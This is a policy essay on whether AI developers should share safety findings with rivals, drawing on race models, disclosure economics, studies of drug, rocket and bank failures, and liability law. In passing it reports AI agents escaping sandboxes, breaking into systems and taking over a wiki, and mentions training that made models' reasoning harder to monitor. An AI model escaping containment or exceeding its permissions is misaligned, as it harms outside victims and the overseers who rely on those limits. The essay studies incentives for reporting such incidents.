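In a hypothetical case, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new agent has a certain hazard. If the hazard is real, there is a 67% chance of an incident that does $200 million of damage, of which the developer would pay $20 million. Delaying the launch to fix the problem would cost the developer $30 million in sales lost to a competitor. It expects to pay about $1.3 million for incidents, so it launches. If a rival then proves that the hazard is real, the developer's expected payment rises to about $13 million. That is still less than the cost of delay, so the developer would make the same decision, even though the total expected damage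 is $134 million.

If the developer had to pay for half the damage, its expected bill would rise from about $7 million before the warning to $67 million after it. It would then delay the launch, so the warning would prevent a dangerous trial. Without liability, a company has little reason to act on a warning, but even a liable company needs to know about the hazard.

The space shuttle programme shows that an organisation can repeat a hazard it already knows about. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the shuttle Atlantis lost foam insulation during a launch, and NASA investigated only minimally because the mission succeeded. The following year, the same kind of event led to the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven. A commission then reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) cites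 the sociologist Diane Vaughan's view that the habit of ignoring failures was the most important organisational cause of both the Challenger and Columbia disasters (quoted in Winnipeg Agilist's *celebrate failure part 1*, 2012).

NASA launched Columbia knowing that Atlantis had shed foam on an earlier flight, so the case is good evidence that an organization can repeat a hazard it knows about. It is poor evidence that competition causes repetition, because Atlantis's safe return may simply have made the foam loss look tolerable.

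An investigator would need dated records to show that an AI developer ran a trial despite a known hazard. The records would have to show that a warning reached people who could stop the trial, and that these people believed it applied to their system. To show that competition was the reason, the records should also show that these people rejected a safer option because of a rival's plans or a launch date. Otherwise, the developer may just have misjudged the risk. Companies rarely publish such records, but a court or regulator might obtain them.

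Hazards that recur within one company are easier to study because a rival's withheld findings cannot explain them. Some of the hazards in the 2026 break-ins recurred after warnings, but a warning given to one team may never have reached the team that ran the next trial. Hazards may also recur by mistake. More than one developer has accidentally graded its models' reasoning, which doesn't suggest that they were unaware of the danger or chose to accept it. An automatic check in the training software would probably prevent more of these accidents than another published warning.

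### Evidence from drugs, rockets and banks

If firms routinely ignored each other's failures, disclosure would be little use. Krieger tested whether drug companies do this, using 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014. Each project was one drug in phase II trials for one disease. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Drug companies learn of each other's failures through press releases, financial filings and other public documents.

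Krieger measured whether a firm became more likely to end its project in the six months after a competitor dropped a related one. He compared these projects with others of the same age, for the same disease, whose firms had received no such news. If the competitor's drug was for the same disease and worked through the same biological mechanism, the rate at which firms ended their projects rose by 109%. If the mechanism was the same but the disease was different, the rate rose by 17%. If only the disease was the same, the rate did not clearly change.

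Firms appear to drop projects in response to a competitor's failure, not just because similar drugs fail at around the same time. Krieger found no significant rise in dropped projects in the months before the competitor's announcement, and the results were much the same for projects that were unlikely to have finished their own first trial. Some firms also gave the competitor's failure as their reason. After Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of a similar drug and cited the failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

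This is strong evidence that firms respond to relevant failures, but most still carry on. The average project had a 1.2% chance of ending in any quarter. Doubling that rate would leave about 95 projects in 100 still running six months after the news. Some firms stop work without announcing it, and when Krieger counts those projects as ended, the average rises to 4% a quarter. Even if the closest failures doubled that rate, more than 80 in 100 would still be running after six months.

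Krieger also roughly estimated what would have happened if firms could not have learned from competitors' failures. They would have ended 129 fewer projects, out of about 2,550, and run 1,683 more quarters of phase II trials, an increase of 3.7%. He puts the research money involved at more than $2 billion. The increase is far smaller than in Akcigit and Liu's simulations, where hiding dead ends added about a third to the time spent on risky research. But their two firms always work on the same line, while only about one in ten of Krieger's projects had a competitor fail with the same mechanism and disease. He also assumes that firms would start the same projects with or without disclosure, and he cannot tell whether they were right to end the projects they did.

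Madsen and Desai studied performance rather than cancellations, using more than 4,600 attempts by organisations in nine countries to launch rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. Accounts of the study give the number of failures as 426 or 443. They modelled each launch's chance of failure statistically and found that organisations improved after their own and other organisations' failures. They found no significant improvement from anyone's successes. strategy+business reports that, a year later, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes.

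These results may be partly a product of the method. Bennett and Snyder criticise studies, including Madsen and Desai's, that predict the next outcome from running totals of past successes and failures. They generated 1,000 random attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure, so there was nothing to learn. When they applied the usual method, each earlier failure still appeared to reduce the chance of another by about three percentage points.

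The reason is clear when the attempts are grouped by their number of earlier failures. Each group, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes that ends with a failure, because a failure puts the next attempt in a new group. Within a group, failure therefore always comes after the largest number of successes, so successes appear in the model to make failure more likely. The estimated effect of failures must then be to bring the risk back down. When Bennett and Snyder applied a different method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failure.

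Bennett and Snyder did not rerun the rocket study, so its result could still be right. The journal Strategy Science gave their criticism a best paper award in 2026. The criticism applies less to Krieger, who looked at decisions made soon after a particular piece of news and did not rely on running totals. His study is the better guide to whether firms act on competitors' failures, although it doesn't show that the firms' later drugs were safer.

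Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether American commercial banks became more likely to survive after other institutions got into trouble. Banks gained more from local troubles than from distant ones, and more from banks that nearly failed than from banks that failed. With thrifts, which are savings institutions, near-failures and failures were equally useful. Near-failures of banks may have helped more because a bank that recovers shows others both what went wrong and how to fix it.

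That seems to conflict with the rocket study, which found that organisations learn poorly from near misses and small failures. The findings may differ because the banks' trouble was more serious and visible. Neighbouring banks will find it hard to ignore one that is close to collapse, but a bit of lost foam is easy to overlook when the launch succeeds. For AI developers, this suggests that competitors can learn a good deal from a near miss, but only if somebody investigates it and describes it properly.

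### How far the comparison with AI goes

Krieger's results and those of Kim and Miner suggest that firms learn most from failures close to their own situation. The leading AI developers use similar methods and sell similar products, so many of one developer's failures may be close to its rivals' situations. That counts against the view that developers can usually learn little from a rival's failure.

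A drug trial has an agreed goal and a fairly clear result, but AI developers have many failures to examine, often with several possible causes. Schulze, Barlow and Angus, in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, note that the evidence for learning from failure comes mostly from settings where causes are clear and failures are rare. It is less certain that organisations learn when causes are obscure and failures are common, as they are in much AI research. Krieger raises a similar doubt about products that combine many technologies, such as self-driving cars.

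The timing of a warning could matter as much as its content. Krieger found that firms with drugs in phase III, the last stage before approval, did not react when competitors failed in phase II. They had more evidence of their own and probably gave it more weight. An AI developer that is weeks from a release and has clean test results may likewise not react to a rival's warning. Not reacting would be reasonable if its tests could detect the hazard, but dangerous otherwise.

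All three studies also involve failures that competitors could find out about. Clinical trials leave public records, and launch failures are hard to conceal, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). The studies can therefore show how firms respond to news of a failure, but not how often AI developers don't receive such news. Because there are only a handful of large AI developers, researchers will never have thousands of comparable projects to analyse and will have to establish case by case what each company knew.

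AI developers may be more willing to act on a warning than Krieger's figures suggest, because they often have less expensive ways to respond than drug companies do. A drug company that learns its compound is toxic usually has to abandon it, and may resist doing so after spending hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI developer can often add a safeguard, retrain the model or restrict what an agent may do, and then continue.

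## The case that disclosure can raise the risk

Disclosure can raise the risk, even though a developer that ignores a rival's warning ends up roughly where it would have been without one. A warning can reveal that the rival is close behind, which gives the developer a reason to hurry. Attackers can read the warning too. And a company that expects to have to publish the safety problems it finds may decide not to look for them.

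### Knowing how close the rivals are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

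A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows every team's capability. The table gives the risk of a disaster when there are two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

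| What the teams know | Risk when e = 1 and µ = 2 | Risk when e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own (private information) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's (public information) | 42% | 67% |

In the middle column, teams that know nothing choose complete safety. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 50.5%. But it would also add a one-percentage-point risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

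A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of c/2. Weak teams take more risk because they seldom win, and their poor precautions matter only if they win.

When every capability is public, the team that is behind drops all its precautions, because it has nothing to lose when e is 1. The leader can then be only as safe as its lead allows. Suppose the capabilities are 1.6 and 1.5. With private information, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of a disaster is 20%. With public information, its lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk is 90%.

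Public information lowers the risk when the teams are far apart. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4, a leader with private information would still choose a safety level of 0.8, since it wouldn't know how far ahead it was. With public information, it would choose complete safety. The damage from close races outweighs this benefit in the middle column of the table but not in the right-hand column, where enmity is lower and capability varies less. So secrecy isn't always safer, even in this model. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to agree on a safer course.

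In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" could argue that AI researchers effectively didn't know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Large developers now sell models that competitors can buy and test, so each has a fair idea of how capable the others are. Disclosure adds most to what competitors know when it concerns a model that is not yet on sale.

### When luck also decides the winner

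In that race, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They study two states racing to build a dangerous technology, and the chance that a state wins depends on its lead in the score:

probability of winning = 1 / [1 + exp(−m × lead)]

They call m the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning when m is 6 and an 88% chance when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

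Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, the ranking changes when m is about 6.

The case of two equally capable rivals shows why luck matters so much. If each dislikes the other's success as much as a disaster, the equilibrium level of safety is 2/m, capped at 1. The risk of a disaster is then 80% when m is 10, 50% when m is 4, and zero when m is 2 or less. In the earlier model, the risk would be 100%, so knowing that a race is close is very dangerous only if cutting corners is a reliable way to win.

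It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI developers is. A company that launches a better model three months early may take customers from a rival, but the rival can win them back with its next release, which suggests that m is low. People who expect the first developer of a far more powerful system to gain a lasting advantage would put m much higher, and they have more reason to worry about disclosure.

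Secrecy can also make a state race when it has no need to. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which publicly showed the Americans that they were behind in a close race. The United States launched its own satellite about four months later. In both cases a rival sped up, which is not quite the same as giving up safety.

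*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some more direct evidence on how people respond to their position in a race. Players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback. They tended to choose the unsafe option less when they were ahead, while falling behind gave them a continuing incentive to choose it. They were also more likely to choose it just after their opponent had. The maximum risk of a setback affected their choices less than either the opponent's behaviour or the state of the race.

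If developers behave similarly, a report that one of them skipped a precaution could encourage the others to skip it too, even if the report also describes the damage. But the players risked only their progress in a game. A company has lawyers, regulators and customers to consider, and a rival's accident might make all of them more demanding.

### News of danger and news of capability

The race models deal with news about how capable competitors are. Their results may not apply to safety findings, which are news about danger.

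Suppose two teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model share an unnoticed flaw that ruins one in five otherwise successful AIs. A leader with a safety level of 0.8 then has a 64% chance of success. If somebody reports the flaw and the repair takes no time, the chance returns to 80%. Neither team's score changes, so neither has a new reason to cut corners. If there is no repair, the report doesn't change either team's best choice, because the flaw reduces the value of a rival's success in the same proportion as the team's own. Real developers, unlike teams in the model, can abandon the race, which makes a warning more useful. A repair that takes time is less certain to help, since a team in a close race may refuse to make it.

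The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had findings of both kinds. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 44 tons to one pound. German physicists would have learned from a reliable low figure that a bomb was practical. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. A warning about that would have helped the Germans much less in building a bomb, although it would have revealed that the Americans were working on one.

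AI developers often can't easily disclose a hazard without also revealing their progress. Suppose a developer reports that its unreleased model can find serious flaws in widely used software without human help. The software's owners learn that they need to make repairs faster, but competitors also learn that a rival has already built such a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds, meaning levels of skill that would pose a severe risk, as a common element of developers' safety policies. A developer that announces it has crossed one of these thresholds is both disclosing a hazard and advertising its progress.

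A report can also reveal that a developer has lost time. If the leader announces that it has paused a model because of a fault, its rivals may see a chance to catch up. In the example with a leader at 1.6, a fall in its lead from 1.2 to 0.1 would raise the risk of disaster from zero to 90%. This seems a better argument for delaying the announcement than for never making it, since rivals would eventually notice that the model had not appeared.

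The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the race model, separates several kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He is most worried about developers sharing source code and scientific results, because this would bring competitors closer together. Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test the controls after its AI is working. If its nearest rival is three months behind, the developer can't finish this work without losing its lead. A close race also makes it difficult to use any safety measure that slows the AI down.

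Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He expects openness about capabilities to have mixed effects, since it could intensify the race but would also give governments and the public more time to prepare. He adds that outsiders may be especially good at finding safety problems, because a developer can more easily deceive itself about whether its AI is safe than about whether it works. Secrecy also has a political drawback. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, observes that many people fear a concentration of power over advanced AI, and thinks the fear is justified.

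One reply to the race argument is that developers can report the hazard without the capability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* distinguishes between saying whether a model exceeds a danger threshold, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 and 3.5, and publishing its scores on tests of dangerous skills, as OpenAI did for o1. Rivals who see only the threshold result still learn whether a model has crossed it, but not by how much, so they have less to measure themselves against.

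The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a threshold statement without the scores. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* treats the statement as a minimum and recommends that companies consider publishing the scores too. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why they think their test results indicate safety, even when a model's scores look high.

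How much a safety warning reveals about a model's capabilities depends on the finding. A developer can explain why penalising a model's visible reasoning made it harder to monitor, or describe a badly configured sandbox, without revealing how capable its newest model is. Tests of dangerous skills are the hardest case because the skill is the hazard. Even then, the capability news goes out of date once several developers have released models with the same skill, while the hazard may remain. Delaying disclosure can therefore remove most of the competitive information, but rivals will run any trials in the meantime without the warning.

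### Testing less in order to have less to publish

Companies might also respond to a disclosure rule by learning less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses firms that don't know how much harm their products do but can pay to find out. Buyers know only the average harm, and they can't tell whether a silent firm has run a test.

Compulsory disclosure makes testing less attractive to firms than voluntary disclosure does. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Buyers become suspicious of silent firms, but because some of those firms haven't tested, buyers are less suspicious than they should be of the ones hiding bad results. Compulsory disclosure stops firms from hiding bad results, which makes testing riskier for them. It also makes it easier for a firm to skip the test, because buyers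 no longer suspect a silent firm of hiding something.

Suppose a product costs nothing to make and different customers value it at anything from $0 to $10. The product is equally likely to be harmless or to do $4 of harm to each customer, and the firm is not liable. At the most profitable price, the firm earns $2.50 per potential customer if buyers know the product is harmless, $0.90 if they know it is harmful, and $1.60 if they know only the average harm. Half of all firms can test for harm at 30 cents per potential customer, and the other half can't afford to.

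- **Compulsory disclosure:** A firm that tests earns either $2.50 or $0.90, which averages $1.70. That is only 10 cents more than it would earn without testing, so no firm pays for the test.
- **Voluntary disclosure:** Buyers expect $2.67 of harm from a silent firm, which therefore earns $1.34. A firm that tests earns either $2.50 or $1.34, which averages $1.92. That is 58 cents more than it would earn without testing, so every firm that can afford the test runs it.

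Less testing isn't necessarily worse for society. In this example, buyers and firms together are slightly better off with compulsory disclosure ($2.40 per potential customer against $2.30), because testing under voluntary disclosure costs money and buyers never hear the bad results. If every firm could test for 11 cents, voluntary disclosure would be better ($2.44 against $2.40). Polinsky and Shavell conclude that, in general, either rule can be better for society.

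The problem disappears if the government can specify which tests firms must run, because firms then gain nothing by choosing ignorance. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators usually know enough to do this well. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. AI regulators would find this even harder, because a list of compulsory tests would cover only hazards that are already known.

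The effect of disclosure also depends on liability. If firms must compensate customers for all harm, however careful the firms were, customers ignore the risk when deciding what to buy. A bad result then doesn't reduce the firm's sales, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. If firms pay only when they were negligent, the original problem remains.

The result also depends on buyers being unable to tell who has tested. If a third-party evaluator announced that it had examined a model, the developer could no longer withhold the findings and appear not to have any. Voluntary disclosure would then deter testing about as much as compulsory disclosure does.

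Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out the main benefit that disclosure might have in AI, which is warning rivals who share the same hazard. They assume that each firm sells a different product with an independent risk so that one firm's result won't affect the others. They also don't measure how much real firms cut their testing when they have to publish.

AI developers will inevitably learn about some hazards, because they have to run a model to train it and some failures are impossible to miss. A duty to publish seems more likely to discourage optional work, such as an extra evaluation or a search through old records. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching old records, and a company that expected a scandal or a fine for whatever it found might put off such a search. Free-riding on public results would discourage the same work.

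Developers would have less reason to avoid tests if they disclosed bad results only to a limited group. Reporting a bad result to a regulator, for example, loses a developer fewer sales than publishing it. Competitors would benefit only if the regulator passed on the warning. The regulator could also require developers to search their records regularly, which would make deliberate ignorance riskier.

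### Weaknesses that attackers can use

Publishing a weakness in a safeguard may help people bypass it. Bostrom mentions cyberattacks and terrorism among the possible misuses of AI, but he expects the near-term effects of openness to be good on balance. He points out that basic AI research is so general that developers can't easily share it for some purposes and not others. He favours exceptions to openness for work with a specific dangerous use, such as code for autonomous weapons.

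Newer work focuses more on whether anyone can respond to misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, argues that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and deal with it. The argument is about releasing models, but it applies to safety findings too. A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix a weakness for every customer at once, but a developer can't fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a published weakness may remain usable for years.

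The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts the results of biological safety tests by how widely a developer should share them. The public would get the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks would also get detailed threat models and a full interpretation of the results. Specific weaknesses in a model would stay private. This protects the most dangerous details, but a competitor may need them to find the same weakness in its own model.

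*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) finds that companies rarely report results from both before and after they add safeguards to a model, and calls for requiring them to disclose the risks it poses without safeguards. Results from before the safeguards are added show how much depends on those safeguards, but also tell attackers what they might gain by defeating them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends giving government AI security institutes access to the unprotected models, which would allow an independent check without publishing the details.

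People who find a flaw in software often tell the company responsible first and publish the details after it has had time to repair the flaw. An AI developer could likewise warn its competitors before it warned the public. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a certain weakness on their own, and competitors need two months to repair it after a warning. Attackers would then have about a 10% chance of finding the weakness on their own before the repair was finished.

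If the developer publishes at once, attackers have two months to use the weakness against every competitor that shares it. If it says nothing and the competitors don't discover the weakness, attackers have a 46% chance of finding it within a year. If it warns the competitors privately and publishes two months later, attackers have about a 10% chance of finding the weakness before the repair. The private warning might leak, but the chance of a leak would have to be about 40% before silence was equally safe over the year. (These numbers are invented, but silence looks worse the longer a weakness would otherwise last.)

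Delay helps less when nobody knows how to fix the weakness. Competitors would be no safer after two months, and publishing the details would mainly help attackers. The developer would have good reason to keep the details private for longer. But it could still tell competitors which safeguard had failed, so they could add another layer of protection or restrict what their models do.

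## Why developers stay silent, and how much they withhold

Keeping a weakness private while rivals repair it protects the public, but developers have many other reasons for silence that serve only themselves. According to a well-known economic argument, such silence shouldn't protect a developer, because customers will assume that a silent company has something to hide.

### Why silence should give a company away

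The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose every developer has tested its new agent for safety, and the possible scores are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, all equally likely. Customers pay a price equal to the score they expect the agent to have. A developer can publish its score or keep quiet, but it can't lie.

If every developer kept quiet, customers would expect a score of 50 and pay 50. Developers with 75 or 100 can earn more by publishing, so they publish. Customers then realise that a silent developer has 0, 25 or 50, and pay it the average, 25. A developer with 50 now does better by publishing too. Customers then pay silent developers only 12.5, so a developer with 25 also publishes. Only developers with a score of 0 have no reason to publish, and customers can work out their score from their silence.

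Economists call this process unravelling. Even complete unravelling would help rivals less than customers, because a rival could infer that a silent developer had a bad result but wouldn't learn what had gone wrong.

In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that unravelling stops early if customers can't tell whether a company has anything to report. Suppose only half of the developers have a score, and the others can't prove that they don't. Developers with bad scores can now pass for developers with none. In equilibrium, those with 0 or 25 stay silent. They make up a fifth of all developers and have an average score of 12.5, while the half with no score are worth 50 on average. Customers therefore pay a silent developer

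(0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 12.5) / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 39

A developer gains by hiding a score of 25 but would still gain by publishing a score of 50. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance that a developer has a score | Scores it hides | Price for a silent developer | Share of silent developers hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 and 25 | 48 | 4% |
| 50% | 0 and 25 | 39 | 29% |
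| 90% | 0 | 18 | 64% |
| 100% | 0, but customers can infer it | 0 | 100% |

A developer can keep its worst result hidden unless customers are certain that it has a result. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model also benefit from customers' doubt, but they choose whether to test, while in Dye's model chance determines whether a firm has a result.

Dye's model may explain why developers publish many test results, fewer incidents and hardly any failed techniques. Customers expect a new model to come with scores on the usual tests, so they would notice if any were missing. They know much less about whether a developer has had an incident, and almost nothing about whether it has abandoned a safety technique. A developer can also plausibly say that it hadn't noticed an incident, as Anthropic could truthfully have said in June 2026.

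Customers may also be too trusting. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory experiment in which one player saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another player guessed it. Players with low numbers often stayed silent, and on average the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. AI customers have more at stake than these players, but they must judge more complicated evidence.

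A company can do more than hide its results. Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four practices: firms influence which research gets done, influence who sees it, shape how much others trust the evidence, and avoid acknowledging risks. A developer that sees agents leave their sandbox and files the event under "interesting research" may not think it is hiding an incident.

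### Competitors

Disclosure can also cost a developer money by giving rivals useful information. Suppose developers' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, customers know this, and publishing costs a developer 20. Every developer with a score below 40 will then stay silent. A developer that scores 40 gets 20 either way, because publishing leaves it with 40 minus 20, and customers pay a silent developer the average of the hidden scores, which is also 20. Robert Verrecchia published a model of this kind in 1983. Customers judge silent developers correctly on average, but they don't see middling results or terrible ones.

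In Akcigit and Liu's race, disclosing a dead end hurts a firm because its rival stops wasting time on it. An AI developer may worry more about revealing how it trains its models. To explain why a safety technique failed, it may have to describe its training data, what its graders rewarded and how long training lasted. A rival could use these details to build a better model.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method, citing competition and safety as reasons. These omissions make it harder for a rival that reads about a safety problem in GPT-4 to judge whether its own model is similar enough to have the same problem, even though the omissions don't directly conceal a hazard.

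Company limits on what researchers can publish come closer to withholding findings. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini model look worse than others. A person close to the company said it didn't block papers on security vulnerabilities.

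These accounts are credible evidence of a policy, but they don't show that a particular safety finding failed to reach a rival. A six-month delay also gives a company time to decide that an unflattering result is out of date and not worth publishing.

### Customers, investors and staff

The wiki episode is the best documented case in which a developer may have stayed silent to protect its reputation. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their report on September 4, 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

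The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders kept the incident hidden while they dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's defence, that the episode wasn't a security incident, could be sincere, but a company already dealing with one scandal has a strong incentive to choose the label that doesn't require another announcement.

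Outsiders rarely see a company's reasons for silence in writing, but they did in an older case at Google. In March 2018, the company found a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private profile data to outside developers. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would draw regulators' attention and invite comparison with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. Google kept quiet until The Wall Street Journal reported the story that October. Investors sued, and its parent company, Alphabet, agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million.

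A planned share offering makes bad publicity more expensive. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At that valuation, a story that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders $15 billion. Employees who own shares would bear some of this loss, including the researchers who decide whether to report a problem.

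But an offering also makes silence riskier. Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement. Under American securities law, investors can sue if that document contains a false statement about something important or omits something important that the law required. After the offering, a company generally has no duty to reveal everything investors would like to know. In a 2024 case about Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against securities fraud, although a misleading half-truth can. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it warns investors that its models "could" escape a sandbox when it knows that one already has.

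A listed company may still disclose bad news. Eleven days after its offering, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

### Lawsuits and regulators

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other unless a privilege protects them, and a company's internal incident report is an obvious one to request. The hearsay rule doesn't usually keep such a report out of court, because a company's own statements can be used as evidence against it.

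The report may hurt the developer even more in a lawsuit over a later incident. If a developer writes in March that its sandbox is unreliable and an agent escapes in June, the victims can use the March report to show that the developer knew of the danger. That helps them prove negligence and may support a claim for punitive damages.

A warning also creates legal risk for the rival that receives it. If developer A tells developer B about a hazard and B carries on, people harmed by B can argue that it ignored the warning. This gives B a reason to act on warnings, but its lawyers may prefer that it not receive any. Voluntary warnings could therefore fail because neither side wants a record of them.

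The law protects some documents, but seldom in a way that helps rivals:

- **Repairs:** Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops victims from using a later repair to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective. Several appeals courts have held that the rule doesn't protect an investigation into what went wrong.
- **Legal advice:** Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a company's staff and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a company usually loses the privilege if it shows the communication to a competitor. Most federal courts say that it also loses the privilege if it gives the document to a government agency.
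- **Preparation for a lawsuit:** The work-product doctrine covers documents that a company prepares because it expects to be sued. It doesn't cover reports that the company would have written anyway.
- **Self-criticism:** A few courts have recognised a privilege for a company's candid review of its own safety. Most federal courts have rejected it or kept it narrow.

These rules have already changed how companies investigate computer break-ins. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One, a bank that had suffered a data breach, to give its security firm's report on the breach to the customers suing it. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the lawsuit. The bank had also circulated the report to four regulators and about 50 employees, which weakened its claim that the document was for its lawyers.

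Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on cybersecurity incidents. They found that lawyers often direct the investigation, limit who can see its findings and sometimes tell investigators not to write a report. If AI developers' lawyers do the same, a safety finding may not reach the developer's own engineers, let alone a rival's.

Congress has limited the use of safety findings in lawsuits in other industries. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to approved safety organisations. Victims of an air crash can't use the official accident board's report as evidence in a claim for damages. AI developers appear to have no comparable federal privilege.

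Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of policy that might improve information about AI risks. These include wider legal privileges and also limits on confidentiality, which would let developers keep less secret. Lawmakers could combine the two by protecting a developer's analysis from plaintiffs only if the developer shares it with other developers. Victims would lose some evidence, so the rule would need to leave the underlying facts available to them.

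Liability is hard to document as a motive because legal advice is privileged. In the wiki case, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation, according to The Next Web. That denial doesn't settle whether lawyers discouraged publication.

The self-driving car company Cruise offers clearer evidence that an AI developer may conceal an incident from a regulator. In October 2023, one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. In November 2024, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. California had already suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

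### Reasons to speak

Cruise's experience shows why a company might disclose an incident even when it would rather not. If someone else reveals the incident first, the company has to explain why it stayed silent as well as what went wrong and how it is fixing it.

Suppose disclosure would cost a developer $10 million and exposure would cost $30 million. Silence is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. If each person who knows about the problem has a 2% chance of telling a journalist, disclosure becomes cheaper once more than 20 people know. Well over 20 people will know about a break-in that involves several teams and an outside victim, but probably not about a failed filter that three engineers tested.

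Fear of exposure therefore pushes developers to disclose incidents more than other safety findings, though rivals are already more likely to hear about incidents. KTVU reports that Google disclosed its models' May 2026 break-ins only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI announced its plan for a reporting framework the day after the outside researchers published.

Credibility is a more general motive for publishing. A developer that publishes some embarrassing results gives readers a reason to believe its good ones. It may also hire researchers more easily, since they often want to publish their work. Apple, known for its secrecy, began letting its AI researchers publish in 2016, partly because the old policy made recruitment difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies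 often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators.

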